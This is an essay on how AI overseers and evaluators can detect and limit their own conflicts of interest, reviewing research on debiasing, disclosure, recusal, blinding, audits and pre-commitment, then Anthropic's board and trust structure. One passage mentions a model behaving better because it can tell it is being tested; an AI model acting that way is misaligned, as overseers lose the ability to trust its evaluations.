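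To approve the download without a review, the board would need to put the chance of bias below 2 percent, the point at which the expected loss equals the $2 million cost. Starting from 50 percent, she could bring the chance that low by passing four blind re-judgements, provided that each was a fresh test. About 35 independent statements of impartiality would also be enough, but with a correlation of 0.5, her colleagues' statements would never be worth more than two independent ones, however many they made.

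## What overseers can do to examine their own motives

An overseer may want to know whether she is biased long before a board asks. She can't rely much on her own sense of the answer, because people who feel they know themselves well are no more accurate than others about how they make choices. Psychologists have tested several alternatives, and some change people's judgements.

### Warnings and good intentions

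Resolving to be fair is probably where most people would start, but it usually doesn't work, though most forensic examiners believe it does. Babcock and colleagues report that in their earlier research on the motorcycle lawsuit, telling people about self-serving bias changed neither the size of the bias nor how often they settled. These people expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. In 1977 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had similarly little success in reducing hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, by telling people about it or advising them to work harder.

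Warnings also do little against anchoring, in which a person's estimate stays too close to a number they have just considered. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022) found in *Replicating Epley and Gilovich* that forewarning people did not reduce the effect. Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020) found in *Designing to Debias* that teaching people in public service about anchoring did not reduce it either.

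Warnings seemed to help Feldman's survey workers and the white judges who guessed that a study was about race, but these people had a fairly clear idea of what fairness required. An overseer reading an ambiguous safety report may not have such a clear idea.

### Looking for reasons to be wrong

The best-supported method is to look for reasons why one's conclusion might be mistaken. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared this with instructions to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced bias more in both of their experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

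Lord and his co-authors think people are often biased because they fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Trying to be fair doesn't solve this problem. An overseer can fairly weigh every consideration she thinks of, but her stake in the outcome may already have influenced which ones she thinks of.

The lawsuit experiment with business students is closer to her situation, because each student had a side and something to gain. After reading the file, half of the students saw a note saying that people in disputes don't always think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case, and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. The note asked them to list those weaknesses. The exercise brought the two sides' predictions closer together and cut average legal costs from $27,308 to $13,478. These effects probably came from the list rather than the note's warning,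 because warnings alone had failed before.

The students who made lists were less biased, but they did not agree more closely about individual cases. The paper's standard errors imply that the gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's predictions had a standard deviation of about $29,000 among pairs who made lists and about $20,000 among the rest. Plaintiffs who made lists were about as likely to predict a lower award than the defendant as a higher one. An overseer who does the same exercise could still badly misjudge a model, but she should be less likely to err in her own favour. Only 23 pairs made lists, so more bias may have remained than the average suggests.

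The method also works on experienced people. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that an anchor (a suggested number) influenced experts less if they first listed arguments against it. Nagtegaal's team tried a quick version with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom, who set a deadline for answering citizens' emails and rated an employee's performance. Giving two reasons why a suggested number was inappropriate reduced its influence, although the benefit depended on the context. The decisions in this study were hypothetical, and an anchor is not a personal stake, so the lawsuit experiment remains the better evidence that the method can reduce self-serving bias.

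An overseer who is inclined to approve a model could write down two specific ways its tests might have missed a danger. For example, the testers may have given up after an hour when a determined attacker would have kept going for a week, or the model may have behaved better because it could tell it was being tested. Nobody else saw the students' lists, so the students had no reason to leave out a weakness that the other side could use. The overseer may likewise be more candid if she writes the first version only for herself.

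### Training

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a single training session has a lasting effect. In the first experiment, 243 people either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. Both taught them about three biases, including the bias blind spot and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks and to interpret evidence as supporting it. The game also gave players chances to show these biases, feedback on how biased they had been, and practice. A second experiment covered three other biases, including anchoring.

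| Average reduction in bias scores | Immediately | Two or three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

Immediately after the first experiment, people who had watched the video recognised the biases better than people who had played the game, scoring 69 out of 100 on average compared with 59. But their own bias had fallen much less than the players' had. People can evidently learn to recognise a bias without learning to avoid it, which may be why warnings so often fail.

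The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking similar tests repeatedly, but that can't explain why the game worked better than the video. The results for the bias blind spot are harder to interpret, because a better score shows that people had become more modest, which they could do without becoming fairer.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge later looked for benefits outside the laboratory, in *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field* (2019). They trained 290 graduate students on professional courses, either before or after the students solved a business case, depending on their timetables. The students did not know that the case was part of the research. In it, a motor-racing team has to decide whether to compete (Association for Psychological Science, *Debiasing Your Decisions*). The story encourages students to say yes, but the data show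 that the engine will almost certainly fail. Students trained before the case were 29 percent less likely to make the wrong choice than those trained afterwards, according to the abstract quoted in MindBlog's *training to reduce cognitive biases* (2019).

This is encouraging, because nobody was prompting the students to think about bias at the time. But the right answer was to withdraw from the race, so students would also have done better if the training had only made them more cautious. Their written answers suggest, though, that they were testing their assumptions more carefully. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* cautions that this was a single field experiment, which researchers still need to repeat in other settings. The students also had no stake in the race. Similar training might help an evaluator notice that she is looking only for reassuring results, but it is much less clear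 that it would offset the influence of her shares.

### Help with remembering a decision

An overseer can also ask someone to help her reconstruct a recent decision. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tried this with 30 students in a version of the swapped-faces experiment. After two of the three swaps, the interviewer showed the student the wrong photograph and asked for the reasons behind the choice. After the other swap, the interviewer left the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student recall the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided, but never asked why. The student turned the photograph over only after these questions.

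Students detected 80 percent of the swaps that followed a guided interview and 33 percent of those that didn't, counting both immediate reactions and answers to questions at the end. The interviews may have made students more willing to speak up, since *Restoring sight in choice blindness* showed that many people notice swaps without reporting them. But this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because all the students had a chance at the end to say what they had noticed.

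The experiment had other weaknesses. The interviewer knew that the student was about to see the wrong photograph and might have given this away. Guided interviews always followed a swap, so a student who had spent half an hour discussing one photograph may have suspected that something was odd about it. Finally, detecting a swap shows that a student remembered which face they had chosen, but the researchers could not check whether the student also remembered their reasons better.

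The interviews are most promising for recovering what someone noticed. Soon after a release decision, a colleague might ask an overseer which part of the test report she opened first, what she thought when she read it, and when she became sure. She may realise that she had made up her mind before she reached the failed tests, which she probably wouldn't have discovered by asking herself whether she had been fair. But she can't remember an influence she never noticed. She also has little reason to expect one interview to improve her later decisions, because the students became no better at detecting swaps when they had no guidance.

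### Meditation

In *Reducing Choice-Blindness?* (2022), Lachaud, Jacquet and Baratgin gave an online version of the faces experiment to 31 people who had meditated several times a week for at least a year and 35 who had never meditated. The meditators reported 63 percent of the swaps, and the others reported 38 percent. The researchers think meditation may help people notice mental processes they would otherwise overlook. They cite Adam Morris, who later ran the study of how people choose homes and films. He suggested in 2021 that people would become conscious of many supposedly inaccessible processes if they paid attention to them.

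However, the researchers compared people who had already chosen to meditate with people who had not. People who take up meditation and keep at it for a year may have been more observant to begin with, or more willing to say that something was wrong. Scores on a mindfulness questionnaire also had no clear relation to how many swaps people detected.

Short exercises look less promising. In *Brief Online Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness Interventions Neither Improve Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness nor Cognitive Biases*, Thiedmann, Dejardin and colleagues tried to replicate a report that a brief online exercise substantially improved people's performance on tests of bias. They used much larger samples and found no benefit. The exercise taught a kind of mindfulness that doesn't involve meditating, so this result doesn't contradict the study of meditators. An overseer may have other good reasons to meditate,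 but there is little evidence that meditating would make her fairer.

### A written routine

An overseer can protect her judgement from some later influences by writing down parts of it before she sees the results. In the lawsuit experiments, people were less biased if they read the evidence before learning which side they were on. An overseer usually can't delay learning her stake, but she can decide what the evidence would have to show before she knows which answer would suit her.

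Suppose an evaluator at a testing firm has to advise whether a new model is too good at cyberattacks to release. The results will arrive on Thursday. On Monday she writes:

| Entry | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Reasons that should decide it | How many of 50 test attacks the model completes with its safeguards on |
| My stake | The developer pays for 40 percent of my firm's work, and I have publicly praised its testing |
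| Case against approving | The testers had only a week, and they tried no attacks in languages other than English |
| Result that would change my decision | I expect to approve, but will advise a delay if the model completes more than five attacks. I think there is a 20 percent chance of that |
| If a rival had built it | I would advise a delay if the model completed more than two |

The last entry surprises her. She looks for a reason, such as better monitoring after release, to allow this developer five attacks and a rival only two, but can't find one. So she lowers the limit to two before the results arrive. Her stake may have affected her answer about the rival too, but she had to give that answer before she knew which number would be convenient.

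On Thursday, she learns that the model completed four attacks. The developer objects that one succeeded only because of a fault in the test computer, and that another was too easy to count. If she accepts both objections, the total falls to two and she can approve the model. Both objections may be correct, but nobody has looked for faults in the 46 attacks the model failed to complete, and some of those might have succeeded on a working computer. She should either check the failed attacks just as carefully or count all four successes.

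The experiments support parts of this routine, especially the case against approving and the timing, but none tested the whole routine. It can also go wrong in ways the evaluator may not notice at first.

She might write her reasons to fit a decision she has already made, perhaps because she has heard rumours about the results. She might also set a limit so high that the model will almost certainly stay within it. A single evaluation won't reveal this, but a series might. If each model really has a 20 percent chance of exceeding her limit, independently of the others, there is about an 11 percent chance that none of 10 models will exceed it (0.8¹⁰), and about a 1 percent chance that none of 20 will. If she approves 20 in a row, she has probably been overestimating the chance that a model would exceed her limits, and should ask whether she set them too high. Vague reasons are another bad sign,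 because a phrase such as "overall safety profile" could justify either decision.

She might also change the limit after seeing the results. She can make this harder by sending a colleague a dated copy on Monday. Some changes are justified, such as when a test turns out to be faulty, but she should add them as new entries without deleting the old ones. She can also count how many of her changes helped the developer. If honest corrections were equally likely to help or hurt it, six in a row would all help it by chance only one time in 64. Real corrections may not be so evenly balanced, but a run like that would be a good reason to ask someone else to review the changes.

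An overseer who follows the routine exactly may still give herself too much credit for it, like the students who flipped a coin and then ignored the result. The routine has helped only if it sometimes changes what she does.

### Keeping to a rule when an exception seems right

On Thursday, the evaluator may think of a good argument for ignoring her limit. She might reason that if she advises a delay, a less careful company could launch first, so approving the model seems safer for everyone.

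In his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, discusses people who seek power for the common good and end up using it for themselves, although many of them were sincere at the start. He suggests that this tendency evolved because people who gained power tended to have more descendants, even if they sincerely believed they were taking it for the good of the tribe.

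If Yudkowsky is right, people will sometimes feel sure that breaking a rule would benefit everyone when it would mainly benefit themselves. He therefore argues that they should keep to certain rules, such as not cheating to gain power, even when breaking them seems likely to do more good than harm. He says human beings can't be as certain that breaking a rule would save lives as philosophers' thought experiments assume, because they have to rely on the same judgement that power distorts.

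The evolutionary explanation is speculative, but the argument requires only that a stake can make an unjustified exception look justified. Suppose an exception to the evaluator's rule is justified in one case out of 100. She recognises 90 percent of these cases, but also wrongly convinces herself that an exception is justified in 10 percent of the others. In 10,000 cases, she would be rightly convinced 90 times and wrongly convinced 990 times. Acting on her conviction would be better than always following the rule only if the average justified exception did more than 11 times as much good as the average mistaken one did harm.

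These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. If she wrongly convinced herself in only 1 percent of the other cases, the justified exceptions would need to do only 1.1 times as much good. So someone could accept that power distorts judgement and still think Yudkowsky's rules are too strict.

Rules can also do serious harm when they don't fit the situation. An evaluator who has promised never to disclose a client's results might discover that a released model is helping criminals attack hospitals. If she keeps her promise, people could die. She could reduce this risk by including an exception for immediate danger to life when she makes the promise, before she knows whom the exception will help, though she won't foresee every case.

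People can choose their rules for selfish reasons too. An executive might adopt the rule "never let a less careful competitor get ahead", which sounds responsible but nearly always favours a launch. Or she might choose a good rule and then decide, whenever it becomes inconvenient, that it doesn't apply.

A rule is more useful if it stops someone from moving in the direction that benefits them. An evaluator who depends on developers for work could be stricter than her written limit, but more lenient only if someone with no stake in the result agreed. A campaigner who raises money by warning about AI would need the opposite rule, and should get that agreement before calling a model more dangerous than her written standard implies.

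## Decision procedures that do not depend on anyone's self-knowledge

An evaluator who needs someone else's agreement before relaxing her standard has given up some control over the decision. Other people can go further and design the decision process so that her motives matter less, whether or not she understands them. Courts, laboratories and regulators have tried several ways of doing this. Some mainly make lying harder, while others also protect against self-deception and motives a person has never noticed.

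### Disclosure

The most common remedy is to disclose the conflict of interest. For example, a doctor tells her patient which drug company funds her research so that the patient can allow for it. But the patient still has to work out how much the funding has changed the doctor's advice, and the doctor may not know either.

In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment on how well people manage this. Cain's doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes it in detail. The participants were 147 students, who estimated the value of six jars of coins. Half, the advisors, examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. The others, the estimators, read an advisor's written suggestion and then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Estimators earned up to $5 for a guess close to the true value.

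Some advisors also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. The rest had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the guess was above the true value, up to a limit. For some of these advisors, the estimator could read about this arrangement in a bold note under the suggestion. All advisors also wrote down their own private estimates and earned a bonus if these were accurate.

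| Averages per jar | Advisor paid for accurate guesses | Advisor paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Advisor paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

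Disclosure led advisors to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators seemed to trust the suggestions less, but the average gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, and that increase could have been due to chance. They made larger errors than estimators who knew nothing about the conflict. They also earned less, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

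One flaw in the experiment was that people tend to underestimate the value of coins in a jar, so inflated advice could accidentally bring them closer to the truth. After disclosure, the average guess almost exactly matched the average true value of $18.16, even though individual guesses were further off than without disclosure. To allow for this, the researchers also compared the guesses with the private estimates of advisors who had no conflict of interest. By that measure too, estimators were less accurate after disclosure.

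Cain suggests that advisors may have exaggerated more to make up for the discounting they expected from estimators, or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. The experiment can't separate these reasons. Anchoring probably explains why estimators didn't discount the advice enough. Cain and Moore also gave 112 students suggested answers to factual questions, such as the population of the United States. Some students learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high or too low, but this warning did not significantly affect their answers.

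A follow-up avoided some of these weaknesses by asking 261 people about the sale prices of local houses. Estimators had much better information and kept the same advisor for four rounds. This time they discounted the advice significantly after disclosure, which tended to make their estimates more accurate. But Cain still reports similar effects on what people earned.

Most professionals also have a reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, let clients give advisors star ratings and use those ratings to choose between them. Each advisor valued two jars, and earned 75 cents for every client who chose them plus 50 cents if the client then picked jar A. When clients didn't know about the bonus, advisors gave a jar about the same value whether or not it was jar A. When clients did know, advisors valued the same jar about 52 cents higher if it was jar A. Clients who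 knew about the bonus were no more suspicious of jar A, and if anything picked it more often.

This result is surprising, but the experiment had only 72 participants, and advisors earned more from being chosen than from the bonus. Reputation might not have kept them honest if the conflict of interest had been larger. An executive whose shares could make her rich has a much stronger reason to risk her reputation than the advisors did.

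Evidence from medicine is more mixed. Deck and Tracy cite research finding that doctors in Massachusetts prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins after the state required disclosure of payments from drug companies. They prescribed fewer generic drugs as well as branded ones, so it isn't clear that patients got better treatment. A later federal law had little effect on average payments, and companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In another study, patients who learned about their doctors' financial ties were better informed, but they trusted their doctors as much as before and were just as likely to keep their appointments.

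Disclosure might therefore change what doctors and companies do even when patients ignore it. Stronger remedies also require it, because nobody can take a decision away from a person with a conflict of interest without knowing about the conflict. But disclosure may not help a listener who can only discount what she hears.

### Recusal

Judges with a conflict of interest are supposed to recuse themselves and leave the case to someone else, but the judge often decides whether this is necessary. A judge may then stay on a case because she looked for bias in herself and found none, which is also why most people believe they are impartial.

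The US Supreme Court considered this problem in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (Justia, 2009), a dispute between two coal businesses. In 2002 a West Virginia jury ordered Massey to pay Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million. Before Massey appealed, the state held elections for its highest court. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help a lawyer named Brent Benjamin defeat one of the sitting justices. That was more than Benjamin's other supporters spent combined. Benjamin won with 53 percent of the vote.

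Caperton asked Benjamin three times to withdraw from the appeal. Benjamin refused each time, saying no objective information showed that he was biased. The court twice overturned the $50 million award by three votes to two, with Benjamin in the majority both times.

In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that Benjamin should have withdrawn. The majority asked whether the average judge in his position would probably be neutral, or whether the risk of bias was too high. They did not question his sincerity or decide whether he was biased. Justice Anthony Kennedy explained that judges examine their motives in private, so others cannot easily check the result. Without an objective rule, people would have little protection from a judge who "misreads or misapprehends the real motives at work".

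The Court had applied similar reasoning to much smaller stakes. In 1927 it disqualified a village mayor who tried people for possessing alcohol and received an extra payment, $12 in this case, only when he convicted them. It did so even though it accepted that many mayors would not let $12 affect their judgement. In 1972 it disqualified another mayor because he was responsible for his town's finances, even though the fines went to the town and not to him. In 1955 it ruled that a judge who had questioned two witnesses in secret and then charged them could not try them himself. An objective standard can therefore cover loyalty and past commitments as well as money.

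Chief Justice John Roberts, who dissented in Caperton's case, thought the new standard was too vague. He listed 40 questions it left open, such as how much money is too much, how long the risk of bias lasts after an election, and whether a close friendship counts. He predicted that people would make more groundless accusations of bias, and that these would damage confidence in judges more than an occasional failure to withdraw. Kennedy replied that the facts were extreme and few cases would come close to them.

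Roberts's objection is a good reason to write specific rules before a dispute begins. An organisation could bar anyone whose shares exceed a certain value from voting on a release. This rule would be easy to apply but would miss friendships and old loyalties, so the organisation could add a broader standard for unusual cases and have someone else apply it.

Recusal works whether people are lying about their bias, deceiving themselves or unaware of it, because it removes them from the decision in every case. But the result also depends on who replaces them. After the first ruling for Massey, two other justices withdrew, one of whom had been photographed on holiday with Blankenship. Benjamin, as acting chief justice, chose their replacements. Those two judges voted on opposite sides, so there is no sign that his choices helped Massey, but someone with a suspected conflict should not choose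 the replacements.

### Blinding

Blinding keeps the expert but withholds information that could bias her. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues tested the effect of such information on five experienced fingerprint examiners. They gave each examiner a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a match about five years earlier but didn't recognise. They falsely said that the FBI had wrongly matched this pair after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three examiners now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one still called them a match.

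Five examiners are too few to show how common such changes are, and some might have changed their minds without the story. Medicine provides broader evidence. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 clinical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. The assessors who knew exaggerated the benefit, measured by the odds ratio, by an average of 36 percent. The comparison is convincing because both kinds of assessor judged results from the same trials.

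Scientists can also hide the answer from themselves while they analyse data. Some teams of physicists have a computer add a secret number to their result, and remove it only after they have settled how to do the analysis. Until then, they can't tell whether correcting an error will bring them closer to the result they hope for.

The evaluator who tested a model with 50 attacks could have used a similar method. When the developer objected to two of the successful attacks, the evaluator already knew that excluding them would let her approve the model. A colleague could have removed the outcomes from all 50 records and asked her which tests were faulty. She would have applied the same standard to successes and failures because she could not have told them apart.

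Blinding works against all three kinds of false report, provided the judge can't guess what has been withheld. An evaluator might recognise a company's model from its writing style. Some judgements also depend on information that reveals what the judge has at stake. A fingerprint examiner can work without knowing that a suspect has confessed, but someone judging whether a model is safe to release may need to know who will use it. In that case, one person can score the tests without knowing whose model it is, and another can consider the scores together with the company's plans.

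Blinding also can't fix a biased choice of what to test. If a company submits only the tests its model is likely to pass, an evaluator who doesn't know the company's name will still see a misleading set of results.

### Choosing and paying the checker

Outside auditors commonly depend for work on the companies they check. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when that changes. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year.

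Factories typically paid about $480 for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one at a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about $800. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements, even though the existing system looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years, and could check the same factory for at most three years in a row. They could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports.

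The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
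- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these repeat measurements earned more.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings at factories under the old rules. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors at these factories reported 7 percent of readings as above the legal limit, but 59 percent of the repeat measurements were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were in a narrow band just below the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

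The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories with the new rules. These firms became more truthful when the factory no longer chose and paid them and someone might check their work, so the improvement did not come just from finding more honest auditors.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Part of that difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their highest readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits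 worth $7,300, though they stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it separately. Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks may also depend on one another. An auditor with a fixed fee could still accept a bribe if nobody checked her readings, and an auditor whom the factory could replace would still want a reputation for leniency.

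These results are strongest as evidence about lying, because many of the auditors were apparently making up numbers. Central payment alone would probably not remove an honest auditor's unnoticed loyalty to a client, which also affected the agents on a fixed fee. Repeat measurements should catch errors whatever their cause, but only in things a second person can measure. For example, another evaluator can repeat a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but it is much harder to check a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

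### Having to explain a decision

Boards often try to prevent bias by making people justify their decisions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when this reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

According to Tetlock, people think more self-critically when they expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, provided they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. An overseer who knows that her board wants a launch can most easily satisfy it by finding reasons to launch. If she doesn't know what her questioners think, she has to anticipate objections from several directions. If she has already announced her decision, she is likely to spend her effort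 defending it.

Kunda found that people also have to expect the questions before they see the evidence. A board could therefore tell an overseer on Monday that two reviewers will question her on Friday about test results that arrive on Wednesday. It could choose the reviewers on Friday morning, so that she can't find out their opinions and write her report to suit them. The reviewers would need to know enough about the subject to recognise a weak answer.

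Accountability can be less helpful in a real organisation, where people usually know what their superiors want. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies discussed an advertisement. Making them accountable could encourage them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A safety team that reports to the head of product may face the same temptation.

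It also matters whether a board judges an overseer by her results or by how she reached her decision. If it looks only at results, she may get credit for a reckless approval that happened to do no harm. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of experiments comparing the two approaches, reports that researchers have emphasised the benefits of judging the process, but that their work has blind spots. One danger is that an overseer who knows reviewers always look for a list of counterarguments can write one after she has made up her mind.

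Questioning an overseer can expose a lie if the reviewers know the facts. It can also counter self-deception if she expects the questions early enough to look for her own mistakes. It helps less with influences she has never noticed, because she can't explain them even when pressed. The reviewers could still ask about something she left out, such as why she repeated only the failed tests.

### Commitments made in advance

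The evaluator who wrote down a limit before seeing her results could still change it on her own. A commitment is stronger when someone else holds it and a given result triggers a specified action without a further decision from her.

Medical researchers have used a version of this. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported on large trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register that measure publicly in advance, only two did. Registration might not explain the whole drop, because the trials may have differed in other ways, such as how good the existing treatments were. But it did stop researchers from quietly choosing a new main measure after seeing the results.

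Choosing a test after seeing the results can do a lot of damage even if every test is reasonable. Suppose a company has three tests for a dangerous ability, and each wrongly passes 20 percent of dangerous models. If the company commits to one test in advance, it will miss 20 percent of them. If it runs all three and then decides which is the most meaningful, it can find a pass for 49 percent (1 − 0.8³), assuming the tests make their mistakes independently. The executive who chooses the test may sincerely believe it was the best one all along.

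A commitment to a limit protects against later bias, even if the person doesn't notice or admit it. It doesn't protect against bias in choosing the limit. People with no stake in the result could set the limit, or the company could set it before anyone knows which model it will apply to.

A commitment to a limit should state who can change it and on what grounds, because some changes are justified. If an executive who wants to launch can grant an exception, she has promised very little. If nobody can, the company may have to follow a rule that everyone now knows is mistaken. Giving the decision to someone outside the company avoids both problems, but only if that person can act quickly and understands the tests.

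### What these procedures cost

Excluding people with a stake in a decision can exclude those who know most about it. Suppose an expert with shares in a company would wrongly approve 15 percent of its dangerous models, 5 percent through ordinary mistakes and 10 percent because of her shares. An outsider without shares who knows less might wrongly approve 20 percent, so replacing her would let more dangerous models through. It may be better to let her explain the evidence and answer questions but not vote. The outsider would then rely partly on a biased account, and so should also hear from another expert.

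Checking everything can be too slow or expensive, so Gujarat's reform repeated only a fifth of the readings. An auditor who files ten false readings still has about an 89 percent chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Random checks therefore work well for people who make many similar decisions, but poorly for a single release that nobody can undo, since it would go unchecked four times out of five.

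Checkers can become loyal to the people they check. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period, the people repeating the measurements might have begun to collude with the auditors. Even without bribes, an outside reviewer who works with the same company for years may come to like its staff or hope for a job there. Replacing reviewers regularly reduces this risk, but each new reviewer has to learn how the company works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where that takes a long time.

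People may also follow a rule's wording while evading its purpose. Cain argues that mandatory disclosure can lead advisors to avoid the conditions that would require it, even at some expense. An executive barred from voting on a launch if she owns shares could sell them and accept a bonus tied to the launch. A broader rule would cover the bonus but bring back the vagueness that worried Roberts.

Finally, somebody has to act on what the checkers find. When a factory's pollution was more than ten times the legal limit, Gujarat's regulator often threatened to close it or had its electricity cut off. It rarely did either to factories slightly over the limit. When auditors began to report more truthfully, the dirtiest factories cut their pollution and the others changed very little.

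## Applying these checks to AI companies, evaluators and governments

Like Gujarat's pollution readings, an AI company's safety test results matter only if someone acts on them. The company's directors and senior executives have that job, so outsiders need to know who chooses them and what they stand to gain.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and the company intends the trustees to be independent and "financially disinterested". Through a company they own, the seven co-founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

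Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains the reasons for the trust. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may legally weigh the public interest against profit, but that legal form doesn't make its directors accountable to the public or align their incentives with the public's interests. The company therefore didn't ask outsiders to rely only on its directors' good intentions.

Letting people with no financial interest in a company choose its directors works rather like recusal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the trust's share carries no economic rights, so the trust itself gains nothing when the company's value rises. In October the four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

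Trustees with no financial interest in the company could still have a stake in its success. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would total more than $110 billion across the co-founders at the price after the share sale. A trustee might run a nonprofit that could receive some of that money. That doesn't mean the prospect has influenced anyone, but the rule against financial interests doesn't cover this kind of influence.

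Trustees may also need help to understand the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If neither the trustees nor the directors they choose can interpret a safety test, they have to rely on explanations from staff who own shares in the company.

The trust's majority on the board can also be fragile. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board in early October, before the share sale. The trust could elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was empty. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

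The founders can also help to abolish the trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this would take the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model.

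The founders would have a large stake in such a dispute. Each founder's shares are worth more than $20 billion, so a 5 percent fall in the price would cost each of them about $1 billion. A founder who had given away 80 percent would still lose about $200 million. Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98 percent and keep a say over the controlling vote. The pledge greatly reduces the money at stake, but the founders keep their power and probably their attachment to the company.

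Jesse Fried, also at Harvard Law School, thinks the arrangement is better if the trustees can be removed. He and Idan Reiter studied companies, including the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, that appointed guardians to protect a mission from investors. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced, against the wishes of its owner, Unilever, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. The next year Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) quotes Fried as expecting removable guardians to "back off" when investors object strongly.

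Fried was describing an earlier version, in which a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. His argument about whether guardians are effective and stable may be right. But trustees who expect to lose a fight may give in without a vote, and outsiders would then see no sign that the safeguard had failed. Under the terms NPR describes, the directors elected by the trust make the final decision only as long as the largest shareholders allow it. Outsiders have to take the founders' word that they would allow it when a delay was expensive.

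### From a commitment to a pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's unilateral commitments to pause. It now supports an industry-wide slowdown. Mowshowitz interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company regardless of what its competitors do, but will do the rest only if they do too.

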